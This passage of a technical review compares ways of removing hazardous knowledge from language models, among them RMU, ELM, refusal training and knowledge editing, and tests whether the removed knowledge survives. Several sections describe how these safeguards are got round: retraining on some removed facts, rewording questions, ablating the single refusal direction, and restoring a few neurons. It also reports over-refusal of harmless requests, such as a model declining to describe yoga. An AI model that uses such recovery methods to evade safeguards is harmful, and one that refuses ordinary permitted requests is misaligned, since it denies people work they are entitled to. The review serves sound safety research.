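Suppose each state had only two numbers, and a word in a hazardous text had the state (4, 3), of length 5. With *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 20, the target is (12, 16), which is four times as long, and the forget loss is 8² + 13² = 233. If a change to the weights moved this state to its target but also shifted the state of every word in ordinary text by one unit, the retain loss would be 1. At *α* = 100, that would add a penalty of 100, cancelling almost half of the 233 reduction in forget loss, so training favours changes that affect only hazardous text.

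Li and colleagues found that later layers have trouble processing such long states when they arise early in the model. They calculated the loss at a single layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory. The 2025 paper *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* still describes RMU as computationally intensive because it requires training on both sets of text.

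Every token of hazardous text gets the same target. Shkabrii and colleagues describe this as collapsing the model's states for such text to a single point, which discards the harmless information in them along with the harmful. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (2025) criticises the random direction as non-selective and proposes a method that moves each state mainly along the features that matter most for the forget set. This method also uses a random direction, so any gain in selectivity must come from how it chooses and weights those features.

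RMU does not train on the WMDP questions, so a low score on them means that the effect has spread from the training text to facts that nobody listed. Edits are not designed to spread this way. The table shows the results before and after RMU. MT-Bench tests conversation and instruction following, and a higher score is better.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
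| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr. SCRUB removed the most biology knowledge of the three, but the model still scored 43.8% on WMDP's biology questions, and its MT-Bench score fell to 1.43, so it could barely hold a conversation. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

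RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text as its retain set than with the harmless biology texts Li and colleagues collected, even though biology texts would seem better suited to preventing RMU's damage to virology. This is because training on material too similar to the forget set could reteach the model what it was supposed to lose.

### Writing like a novice

After RMU, a model often produces nonsense when a question involves the forbidden subject, because the random vector disrupts its processing without specifying what it should output instead. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) instead aim to make the model continue a hazardous text as a novice would. Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), has three steps.

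1. The original model predicts the next word of a hazardous text three times: once with no introduction, once after an introduction that presents the author as an expert, and once after one that presents the author as a novice.
2. A formula combines the three predictions, raising the words a novice would be likelier to use and lowering those an expert would.
3. Training adjusts a small set of added weights, mostly in early layers, until the model's own predictions match the combined ones.

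For a next word *w*, the combined prediction is

$$P'(w) \propto P(w)\left(\frac{P(w \mid novice)}{P(w \mid expert)}\right)^{\eta}$$

where *η* sets the strength. Suppose a text about orvite is about to name its colour, and the only candidates are "blue" and "green". The model gives "blue" a probability of 90%, both with no introduction and as an expert, but 50% as a novice. At *η* = 1, the combined probability of "blue" is 50%, the same as the novice's. At *η* = 2 it falls to 10%. That is too strong, because a model that reliably avoids the right answer also gives it away.

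A second loss keeps predictions on other text close to the original model's. Smaller models also need a third, which trains them on fluent text generated with the same formula. Without it, Zephyr-7B produced gibberish on the erased subject.

Gandikota and colleagues proposed three tests for whether a model has lost a concept:

- **Innocence:** the model should do no better than chance on questions about the concept, and its internal states should not reveal the answers either.
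- **Specificity:** it should do as well as before on everything else.
- **Seamlessness:** it should still write fluently when a prompt mentions the concept.

A later version of the paper adds resistance to attacks as a fourth test. The seamlessness test uses a different language model to calculate the perplexity of the altered model's text, and lower perplexity is supposed to mean more fluent text. The table compares ELM with RMU on the same models and subjects.

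| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity of its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |

On Zephyr, ELM and RMU removed about the same amount of knowledge, and ELM's main advantage was more fluent text. On Llama, ELM removed far more and did less damage. Some of that gap may come from RMU's settings. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that, in a separate experiment on Harry Potter, a more thorough search for settings might have improved RMU's results.

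Low perplexity does not always indicate good writing, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. On the base version of Llama 3 8B, perplexity fell from 9.1 in the original model to 4.1 with RMU and 4.5 with ELM. It is unlikely that removing the model's knowledge of a subject made it write better about that subject.

Fluent text may still not be useful. In one of the paper's examples, the ELM version of Zephyr is asked about virus families and vaccine development. It gives a vague reply and adds that the subject sounds too dangerous to pursue, which would not help a vaccine researcher. Gandikota and colleagues list damage to closely related concepts as a limitation of ELM, and the RippleBench tests also found this damage.

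ELM also worked on larger models. It reduced Qwen2.5-32B's biology score from 82.7% to 33.1%, while MMLU fell from 80.8% to 78.4%. ELM's third loss term was unnecessary at that size.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good replies, including polite refusals of harmful requests. Preference training then shows it pairs of replies to the same request, one better than the other. For a harmful request, the better reply is a refusal. In the older form of preference training, a second model learns to score replies and the main model learns to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains on the pairs directly:

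$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *y*₊ is the refusal, *y*₋ is the harmful answer, and *π*₀ is a frozen copy of the model. NPO keeps only the *y*₋ term. At the start of training, the two models are identical and the full loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the loss at *β* = 1 falls to about 0.22. This can happen without the model losing any of the facts in the harmful answer, because the loss depends only on the probabilities of the two replies.

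There is some evidence that the facts remain in the model after refusal training. Work reviewed in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* found that training after the initial stage barely changes where a model stores facts, but substantially changes the internal directions linked to refusal. Another study it reviews found that DPO left the weights that promote toxic language largely unchanged and made small changes elsewhere that steered the model around them.

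*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studies 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and finds that a single direction in each model's residual stream largely governs whether it refuses. The paper finds this direction by comparing the model's average internal state on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Refusal is fragile because anyone who can change a model's internals can disable this direction with little loss of ability, and the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share.

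For a closed model, where users cannot reach the internals, refusal has an advantage over unlearning because it can depend on what the user wants to do with a fact, so the fact can stay available for other purposes. This may explain why refusal did better than unlearning in the ConceptGuard tests.

### Editing a fact into a refusal

An edit that replaces a fact's object with a refusal can produce the same behaviour as refusal training, one fact at a time. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat unlearning as a special case of editing in which the new answer is some form of "I don't know". They compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods on two tasks.

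In the first task, the models had to forget the answers to 40 of 217 questions about authors and other general knowledge, which they had learned in their original training. In the second, the researchers trained the models on 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts, arranged like a knowledge graph, and then had them forget the answers to 20 of them.

They measured the share of the right answer's words that appeared in each reply, *R*, and combined the results for facts to forget and facts to keep:

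$$S = 1 - R_{forget} + R_{retain}$$

A perfect method would score 2. A model that forgets either everything or nothing scores 1. The table gives selected scores, calculated from the published results. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with an added loss on facts to keep. WISE stores its edits in a side memory instead of changing the main weights.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, general knowledge | Mistral-7B, general knowledge | Llama 2 7B, contracts | Mistral-7B, contracts |
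|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| ROME | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

The paper labels the third method DPO, but the formula in its appendix doesn't compare preferred answers with rejected ones. It describes ordinary training on "I don't know" answers and on facts the model should keep. The experiment therefore compares editing with a simple form of refusal training, not with the preference training that developers normally use.

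Li and colleagues conclude that editing is a strong baseline for unlearning, especially for knowledge from a model's original training. In the table, that conclusion depends on the Llama 2 results. AlphaEdit scored highest on Llama 2 because the edited model's replies contained only 8% of the right words for facts to forget and 69% for facts to keep. On Mistral, gradient difference removed the forgotten answers from the replies entirely and scored higher than AlphaEdit.

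The preprint by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) adds results for general knowledge on Llama 3.1 8B. AlphaEdit again had the best score, 1.33, but its replies still contained 52% of the words it was meant to remove. Gradient difference scored 0.97 because it removed almost nothing. The researchers took its learning rate from earlier work, so its failure may be due more to the settings than to the method.

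Editing did worse on the contracts. Li and colleagues suggest this is because models store recently trained facts differently from older ones, but the similarity of the contracts could also explain it. When Llama 2 was made to forget 40 contract facts instead of 20, AlphaEdit reduced the score on the remaining contracts from 1.0 to 0.01, but the score on general knowledge fell only from 0.82 to 0.73. With gradient difference, the scores were 0.80 on the remaining contracts and 0.77 on general knowledge. Contracts of the same form probably have keys that overlap in directions AlphaEdit's Wikipedia sample does not protect. If so, the contracts are a better guide than the general questions to how editing would affect harmful knowledge, which is also closely related to harmless knowledge.

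The comparison was uneven in two ways. Gradient difference and the "I don't know" training could train the model on facts it should keep, while the editing methods could not. The researchers also used only 1,000 text samples to work out what AlphaEdit should protect, to save computing power. Fang and colleagues had used 100,000, so AlphaEdit might do better with its usual settings.

Rewording the questions weakened most methods on Llama 2. The share of correct words in the replies rose from 30% to 42% for gradient difference and from 28% to 46% for WISE. Among the methods that left the model usable, AlphaEdit's share changed the least, rising from 8% to 14%.

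ROME and MEMIT badly damaged the model's general knowledge, as they often do after many separate edits. Li and colleagues remedied this by joining five questions into a single edit, which works only for removal because many questions can share one refusal. Forgetting 80 facts then took 16 edits instead of 80, and ROME scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64. But gradient difference was also close at that size, at 1.60, and with a forget set of intermediate size it scored higher than AlphaEdit (1.64 against 1.58). On Llama 2, editing was clearly ahead only for the shorter lists.

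An edited model's replies can also be odd. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, a model edited with AlphaEdit answered "204 years ago". To get better refusals, the researchers had the model write a refusal for each question in advance, naming the subject it claimed not to know. Twenty people then rated the replies from 1 to 5. AlphaEdit was the best method at forgetting, but its replies still averaged only about 2 for trustworthiness, compared with about 3 for WISE.

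None of these facts was hazardous, and each was a single answer to a single question. In the PISCES experiments, RMU worked better than MEMIT or AlphaEdit on whole concepts. An edit is probably the better choice only when a developer can name the few facts that need to be suppressed.

### Editing one layer to refuse

ROME needs a subject, such as the Space Needle, to locate an edit. A harmful request may be several sentences long with no clear subject, and the harm lies in the reply as a whole. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts editing to such requests. It introduces a benchmark, SafeEdit, built from 540 harmful questions in nine categories and 48 attack prompts, and a method called DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring).

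DINM starts with one harmful request, a safe reply and an unsafe reply. It runs the model on both replies and picks the layer where the internal states differ most:

$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell} \|h_\ell^{safe} - h_\ell^{unsafe}\|$$

DINM then trains only the second MLP matrix in that layer, the one ROME edits, to make the safe reply more likely. A penalty discourages changes to the model's answer to an ordinary question. It also ends every request with a short instruction to answer if the request is reasonable.

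The safe reply is a refusal, so in practice DINM is refusal training confined to one matrix, and it does not target any specific fact for removal. Wang and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the same two models and test set. They used a classifier to label replies as safe or unsafe and a trivia test to measure general knowledge.

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat: safe replies | Trivia | Mistral-7B: safe replies | Trivia |
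|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 55.2% | 48.0% | 51.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 54.6% | 87.5% | 10.3% |
| DPO | 84.2% | 50.1% | 93.7% | 6.1% |
| DINM | 92.2% | 51.6% | 97.1% | 42.9% |

DINM produced the most safe replies on both models, although it trained on one example at a time and the other methods needed far more data. It also preserved much more of Mistral's trivia knowledge. Preference training cut Mistral's trivia score from 51% to 6%, which is an extreme drop, since developers routinely use this training on models that can still answer trivia questions afterward. The Mistral comparison therefore probably used poor versions of the standard methods.

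The added instruction explains part of DINM's success. In a separate test on Llama 2, the average share of safe replies was about 44% for the original model, 65% with the instruction alone, 82% with the training alone and 89% with both. Choosing the right layer mattered less on Llama 2 than on Mistral. Using a random layer gave 80% safe replies on Llama 2, and 68% instead of 97% on Mistral.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that DINM partly erases the source of harmful replies, while DPO and supervised fine-tuning only bypass it. They trained a probe to detect toxicity in the edited matrix. DINM lowered the probe's reading by 2.72%, and the other two methods hardly changed it. A reduction that small still leaves nearly all of the measured toxicity in the weights.

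They also noticed that models edited with DINM repeated themselves and sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, show that this repetition can inflate safety scores. If a model answers a harmful request with "Car. Car. Car.", a safety classifier counts the reply as a success because it contains nothing unsafe, which they call pseudo-detoxification.

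In a test of DINM on six models with 50 requests, one fairly strong setting eliminated nearly all unsafe replies, but Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B then produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe replies without noticeable repetition. Weaker settings caused less repetition but left more unsafe replies. DINM's best result in the original paper was also on Mistral. Some of the replies counted as safe there may have been nonsense, although the two tests did not necessarily use the same settings.

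Dong and colleagues then counted both unsafe and repetitive replies as failures, tuned the settings for each model, and applied ten edits one after another. A reliable method should reduce failures with each edit, but this happened only on Llama 2. On Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3-8B, the edits led to severe repetition. On Ministral, later edits seemed to undo earlier ones, and even Qwen2 got worse after eight edits. The team tried only one order of edits, but a reliable method should not depend on a favorable order.

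Edits made in English also protected most models poorly against the same attacks in other languages, with Qwen2 again the main exception. ELM was tested only on English text, so it is unclear whether its unlearning holds up in other languages. Dong and colleagues' study removes much of the evidence that editing beats preference training, but it doesn't show that preference training is better, because they did not test DPO.

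### Knowledge and toxicity need different training

DINM's results concern harmful replies, and a method that works on those may not work on knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, published in May 2026, tested the reverse case with a version of RMU modified to remove dangerous knowledge. This version compares only the directions of the internal states, not their lengths, and adjusts *α* during training instead of fixing it in advance. Applying the same objective to toxic language reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

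They then designed a separate objective for toxicity. At each of several layers *i*, a simple classifier finds the direction *d*ᵢ that best separates toxic from ordinary text. Training pushes the model's state at the last token of a toxic text, *h*ᵢ, away from that direction:

$$L_{forget} = \sum_i (h_i \cdot d_i)^2$$

The loss is zero when the state has no component along any of the directions. This version reduced toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, changing one or two layers had little effect, and changing three or more worked better on average. The directions differed considerably from layer to layer, which helps explain why changing one layer was not enough.

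On the paper's WMDP score, which combines forgetting with general ability, the new knowledge objective beat RMU on three models (0.43 against 0.40 on Mistral-7B, for example) but scored 0.00 on Llama 3.1 8B. The original Llama model scored 0.29, so the training probably reduced its general ability to chance. The paper doesn't report using the toxicity objective on dangerous knowledge, so only half of the contrast has direct support.

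It does fit the pruning experiments, in which harmful replies were easier to separate from other abilities than factual recall was. A developer who wants a model to be less abusive and also ignorant of a dangerous subject will probably need a separate method for each.

### Keeping the graph outside the model

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and use a knowledge graph outside the model to guide it towards safer answers, as *KG-DF* (2025) and *WalkSafe* (2026) do. This graph is a real database, so removing an edge doesn't cause the side effects of editing weights. However, the protection depends on how well a user's question is matched to the graph, and the graph doesn't help with questions about topics it doesn't cover. As with GUARD-IT, anyone who can download the model can run it without the safeguard.

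### The comparisons side by side

Most of these experiments tested both methods on the same model and the same questions, but fewer gave them the same training data.

| Comparison | Same model and test | Same training data | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit and gradient difference, 40 general facts | Yes | No, only gradient difference trained on facts to keep | AlphaEdit on two Llama models, gradient difference on Mistral |
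| AlphaEdit and gradient difference, 20 contract facts | Yes | No, for the same reason | Gradient difference on both models |
| RMU and ELM, hazardous knowledge | Yes | Yes, the same forget texts | About equal on Zephyr, ELM on Llama 3 |
| DINM and DPO, harmful replies | Yes | No, DINM used one example at a time | DINM, but repetition may count as safe |
| Knowledge and toxicity objectives, toxic language | Yes | Yes | Toxicity objective |

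None of these studies compared an edit, an unlearning method and full preference training on hazardous knowledge, so the choice between them depends largely on what each one changes and how it fails.

| | Knowledge edits | General unlearning | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One or a few MLP matrices, for each listed fact | Several layers, for a whole subject | Which reply the model prefers, usually through weights across the model |
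| What researchers measure | Whether the old answer appears, and whether neighbouring facts survive | WMDP for the subject, MMLU for the rest | The share of harmful requests that get a refusal or a safe reply |
| Cost | Little computing, but someone must list the facts | A training run on text to forget and text to keep, about an hour on up to four graphics processors for a 7–8B model in the May 2026 study | Many example replies or pairs of replies, and a training run |
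| Damage | Facts with similar keys, and sometimes the whole model after many edits | Neighbouring subjects such as virology, and nonsense or vague replies on the topic | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Known weakness | Other facts and other layers can still lead to the answer | A low test score may reflect suppression, not erasure | The knowledge stays in the weights, and one direction largely controls access to it |

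## Whether the knowledge is still in the weights

A model that scores 25% on WMDP after unlearning, the score for guessing, may have lost the hazardous facts, or it may still hold them but be unable to use them on this kind of test. The usual scoring counts only the answer letters. If unlearning trained a model to favour "B" on every question, its score would fall to about chance on a test whose right answers were spread evenly over the letters, even if its knowledge had not changed. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that answer formats explained the low accuracy of some unlearned models on the biology questions. One of its scoring methods gave a model 25% whenever the written reply did not contain a choice in the expected form.

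Researchers therefore try to recover a removed fact in other ways. They reword the question, compare the probabilities of the full answers, inspect the model's neurons, or retrain the model on some of the removed facts to see whether the others come back. Any of these tests can show that a fact has survived, but none can prove that it is gone, because an untried method might still recover it.

### Erasure in a network small enough to read

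In a very small network, the difference between suppression and erasure is visible in the weights. Suppose a network knows the colours of two invented minerals, orvite (blue) and velsite (green). Orvite's key is *k* = (1, 0) and velsite's is (0, 1). The network multiplies the key by a matrix *W* and then by a single number *g*, which gives one score for "blue" and one for "green":

$$s = g\,W k$$

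At first *W* is the identity matrix and *g* is 1, so orvite scores (1, 0) and velsite (0, 1).

A developer who wants the network to forget both colours could set *g* to 0 or set every entry of *W* to 0. Either way, both minerals score (0, 0), so nobody can tell the two networks apart by asking about colour. But anyone who reads *W* can still find both colours there if the developer only set *g* to 0. Setting *W* to 0 removes them, although a reader might suspect from the zeros that the matrix once held something.

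Retraining on velsite alone also separates the two networks. If *t* = (0, 1) is the target, the loss and its gradients are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|t - gWk\|^2$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = -g\,(t - gWk)\,k^T, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = -(t - gWk)\cdot Wk$$

In the suppressed network, *g* = 0, so the gradient for *W* is zero and the first training step changes only *g*. Raising *g* restores both velsite's colour and orvite's. In the erased network, training fills in velsite's column of *W* and leaves orvite's column empty. The table shows orvite's scores for blue and green, assuming training takes very small steps until velsite's answer is right.

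| Network | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining on velsite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed (*g* = 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.79, 0) |
| Erased (*W* = 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The retraining data never mentioned orvite, so the network's answer about the mineral's colour can only have come from its own weights. The same test works on a large model, even though it has billions of weights and no column reserved for one mineral.

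### Retraining on some of the removed facts

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ran this kind of test on language models in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). After unlearning, they gave an attacker some of the facts the model was supposed to have lost. The attacker fine-tuned the model on those facts and then tried to recover others of the same kind, chosen so that nobody could work them out from the first group. Birthdays would work, for example, since knowing one stranger's birthday doesn't help you guess another's.

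For facts that models had learned in pretraining, their original training on a very large body of text, accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. For example, a model that originally scored 80% on a four-option test would return to about 70%. If it had lost the facts, it should have stayed near 25%, the score expected from guessing.

Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. Many unlearning experiments, including those on TOFU, use facts added by fine-tuning. A method that does well on TOFU may therefore do worse on hazardous facts, most of which a model learns in pretraining.

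A rise in the test score after retraining can overstate how much knowledge has returned. The post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes an experiment in which further training on an unrelated subject raised WMDP accuracy for five of six unlearning methods. Since unrelated text cannot teach a model hazardous facts, these gains suggest that the facts were there all along. For one method, gradient difference, however, MMLU accuracy also rose, which suggests that the model had become more capable in general. Only 40–47% of the recovered answers seemed genuine when the researchers examined them. The others came with contradictory reasoning or garbled text, but a multiple-choice test still counts them as correct.

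### Asking in other words

Retraining requires access to the weights, but anyone can reword a question. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested how much this recovers. The team came from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, and Microsoft Research publicised the results in November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

They taught Llama 3.2 3B about TOFU's 200 fictional authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods did not change the weights. One added trained vectors to the prompt, and the other added examples with wrong answers. The other four methods, NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU, changed the weights. Like NPO, AltPO lowers the probability of the true answer, but it also rewards plausible alternatives.

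TOFU's standard measure, Forget Quality, is the *p*-value from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model behaves differently from a model that never saw the forgotten authors, when both are asked about those authors. A value near 1 means the test found no difference. The two prompt-based methods' Forget Quality fell below 0.01 when the forget set grew to 20 authors, so Gupta and colleagues left them out of the next stage.

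For the four remaining methods, Gupta and colleagues used another language model to write questions about two of the authors in eight styles and to reword a question if the first attempt failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the right answer it contained, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

| Method | Forget Quality | Replies that leaked |
|---|---|---|
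| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

SimNPO had an almost perfect Forget Quality but still leaked on three-quarters of the questions. The small forget set may partly explain this mismatch. With only 40 questions, a statistical test can easily miss a real difference between two models, so a high *p*-value is weak evidence that they behave alike.

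The amount of leaked knowledge depended heavily on the style of question. Multiple-choice questions produced the fewest leaks, in 45–50% of cases for three of the methods and 70% for RMU. Some open-ended styles produced leaks in more than 80% of cases for every method. WMDP uses only multiple-choice questions, so it may underestimate how much knowledge a model retains.

The leakage rates probably overestimate how much knowledge survives. In the paper's main example, the fictional author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. A model that had never seen these authors would also get some answers partly right, and its leakage rate would be a better baseline than zero. The judge also made mistakes. When a person checked ten replies without knowing the judge's verdicts, the two agreed on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted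 a plausible but wrong answer as a leak.

Translating the questions into seven languages recovered much less, with leaks in 33 of 1,116 cases (about 3%). Gupta and colleagues did not have the questioning model push for an answer in this test, and they measured leaks by matching words. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Arabic or Hindi would share almost no words with them. That could explain why neither language produced any leaks, while German produced leaks in 10% of cases for all four methods.

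### Comparing the probabilities of full answers

Tests with reworded questions still depend on what a model writes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the models' internals instead. Their study, part of the Anthropic Fellows programme, appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog on 23 November 2026. It used WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions to study 23 publicly released models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity. According to the news site Infobae, these models' accuracy on the standard test had dropped towards chance, while their general performance had held up.

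Shone and Dunlap then took away the letters and compared how probable each model found the text of each answer. The probability of a text *y* after a question *q* comes from the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid q) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about the colour of orvite is "blue", option A. After unlearning, a model might give the letter B a probability of 40% and the other letters 20% each, so it gets the question wrong. The same model might still rank the right answer first when scored on the words instead of the letters, giving "blue" a probability of 3% and every other colour less than 1%.

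In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Random guessing would rank it first only 25% of the time, so those models must have kept something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Some of this may not be knowledge of cybersecurity, because a model can also favour an answer for its more plausible wording. The proportion, about 60%, can't be taken as the failure rate of unlearning methods in general, because the sample included only models that developers had chosen to release, and several used related methods.

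The other nine models had not necessarily lost the knowledge. A question about cybersecurity is itself cybersecurity text, and in some models such text disrupts the processing that would produce an answer. Comparing the probabilities of full answers avoids problems with answer letters and formats, but it does not avoid a disruption that begins when the model reads the question.

### Noise triggered by cybersecurity text

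This disturbance is one of two mechanisms that Shone and Dunlap found. They compared each MLP neuron's activity before and after unlearning. In the models that did best on the standard test, some neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but remained weak on other text, according to Infobae. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular kind of input. The extra activity adds noise to the residual stream, which keeps the model from calculating the answer correctly but leaves the stored knowledge in place.

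As a simplified example of how noise can do this, suppose the residual stream carries the answer "blue" as the state (3, 0), and the overactive neurons add (0, 30), which has nothing to do with colour. Transformers rescale the state before each processing step. Rescaled to length 1, the original state would be (1, 0), but the noisy state (3, 30) becomes about (0.1, 0.995). The "blue" component is still 3 before rescaling, but later layers receive it at about a tenth of its usual strength.

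RMU's training objective would encourage something like this, because it moves the internal states for hazardous text towards a random vector. Other methods seem to produce a similar result, although their objectives don't explicitly require it.

Shone and Dunlap also checked whether the altered neurons were responsible for the lost answers. A model of this size has about 460,000 neurons. In several of the unlearned models, restoring a few dozen of them to their original behaviour moved some of the suppressed answers back into first place, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. So few neurons are unlikely to contain all the recovered facts, so they had probably been blocking access to facts stored elsewhere. The check requires the original model, which still has the knowledge, so it is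 more useful for diagnosing an unlearning method than for attacking one.

### Answers suppressed near the output

The second mechanism appeared in models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR. These models seem to compute the right answer in their middle layers and suppress it just before the output. The small network with *g* = 0 is an extreme case, because *Wk* still contains the colour and only the last step removes it. The finding agrees with the theoretical argument in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that training can change a model's output without removing the information from its internal states.

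Here the altered neurons had been active on all kinds of text. Unlearning made them 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active with TAR, ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports. Because these neurons are so general, the damage affected ordinary text as well as text about cybersecurity. This could help explain the steep losses that TAR caused at every distance from the target topic in the RippleBench tests.

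Shone and Dunlap also tested two other methods, K-FADE and CUT. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the models' internal states in one common direction, and the right answer ranked first on 32–47% of the questions. When Shone and Dunlap cancelled this shift, the share rose to 72–84%. Cancelling a single direction adds no information about cybersecurity, so nearly all of the improvement must reflect knowledge that the models still had.

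In both mechanisms, the suppression is a side effect of how training lowered the loss. These results give no evidence that the models were withholding answers on purpose.

### Why the standard test favours hiding

Shone and Dunlap think that a method that actually erased hazardous information might do badly on today's tests, because WMDP includes questions about facts that may not appear in the forget set. If a method erased only what was in those texts, the model would keep most of the other facts and still answer many of the questions correctly. To get a low score, the method must also affect facts outside the forget set.

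Recognising the subject is the easiest way to do that. Once training has produced neurons that detect cybersecurity text and add noise, they disrupt answers to every question on the subject, including questions about facts that were not in the training texts. A broad trigger therefore scores better on the test than accurate removal does. This helps explain why the models with the best scores were the ones that behaved as if they had a backdoor.

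According to Infobae, the researchers suspect that a trained model may be unable to completely forget cybersecurity facts that were not in the forget set. They propose keeping hazardous knowledge separate from the start of training, as Anthropic does in its experimental method GRAM.

Experiments in the companion post suggest what removing a fact from a real model would involve. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, the researchers had to intervene on between 44 and 273 neurons. One of the facts was that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. When the researchers disabled the neurons behind it, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. The model seems to have lost this fact and answered from the remaining clues. By contrast, most of the suppressed answers in the 14 models had stayed ranked first throughout.

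The same neurons often help recall other facts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the output towards "John" both when a question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron arguably has a single function, since it makes the same contribution each time, but removing it to suppress a fact about hacking would also weaken the model's recall of one about the Bible.

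### Evidence from edited models

Deeb and Roger, Gupta and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap all studied unlearning by training, so their results may not apply to knowledge edits. A ROME edit would nearly erase a fact if the model stored it only in the matrix that the edit changes, but models usually have several routes to a fact.

As with training, the direct evidence suggests that edits leave the knowledge in the weights. In the PISCES experiments, retraining Llama on text that did not contain the answers restored its full original accuracy after edits with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Two papers from late 2026, *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues) and *The Tokens Remember* (Baser and colleagues), found that edited models can often still produce the original answer without further changes to their weights.

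These papers tested edits to ordinary facts, and most of the edits replaced one answer with another. Nobody has shown in the same detail what happens inside a model after an edit to hazardous knowledge, or whether edits rely on anything like the noise that Shone and Dunlap found. Edits have less need for such a trigger because they only have to change the listed facts. For the same reason, they don't suppress facts that the developer left out, including those that allow multi-hop leakage.

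### Attempts at deeper removal

Some newer methods try to remove the information from a model's internal states as well as from its answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes one called PARS, which uses a probe, a small classifier used to detect a fact in the model's internal states. PARS rewards changes that make the probe fail. It did better than earlier methods against retraining, jailbreaks and repeated sampling of the model's answers.

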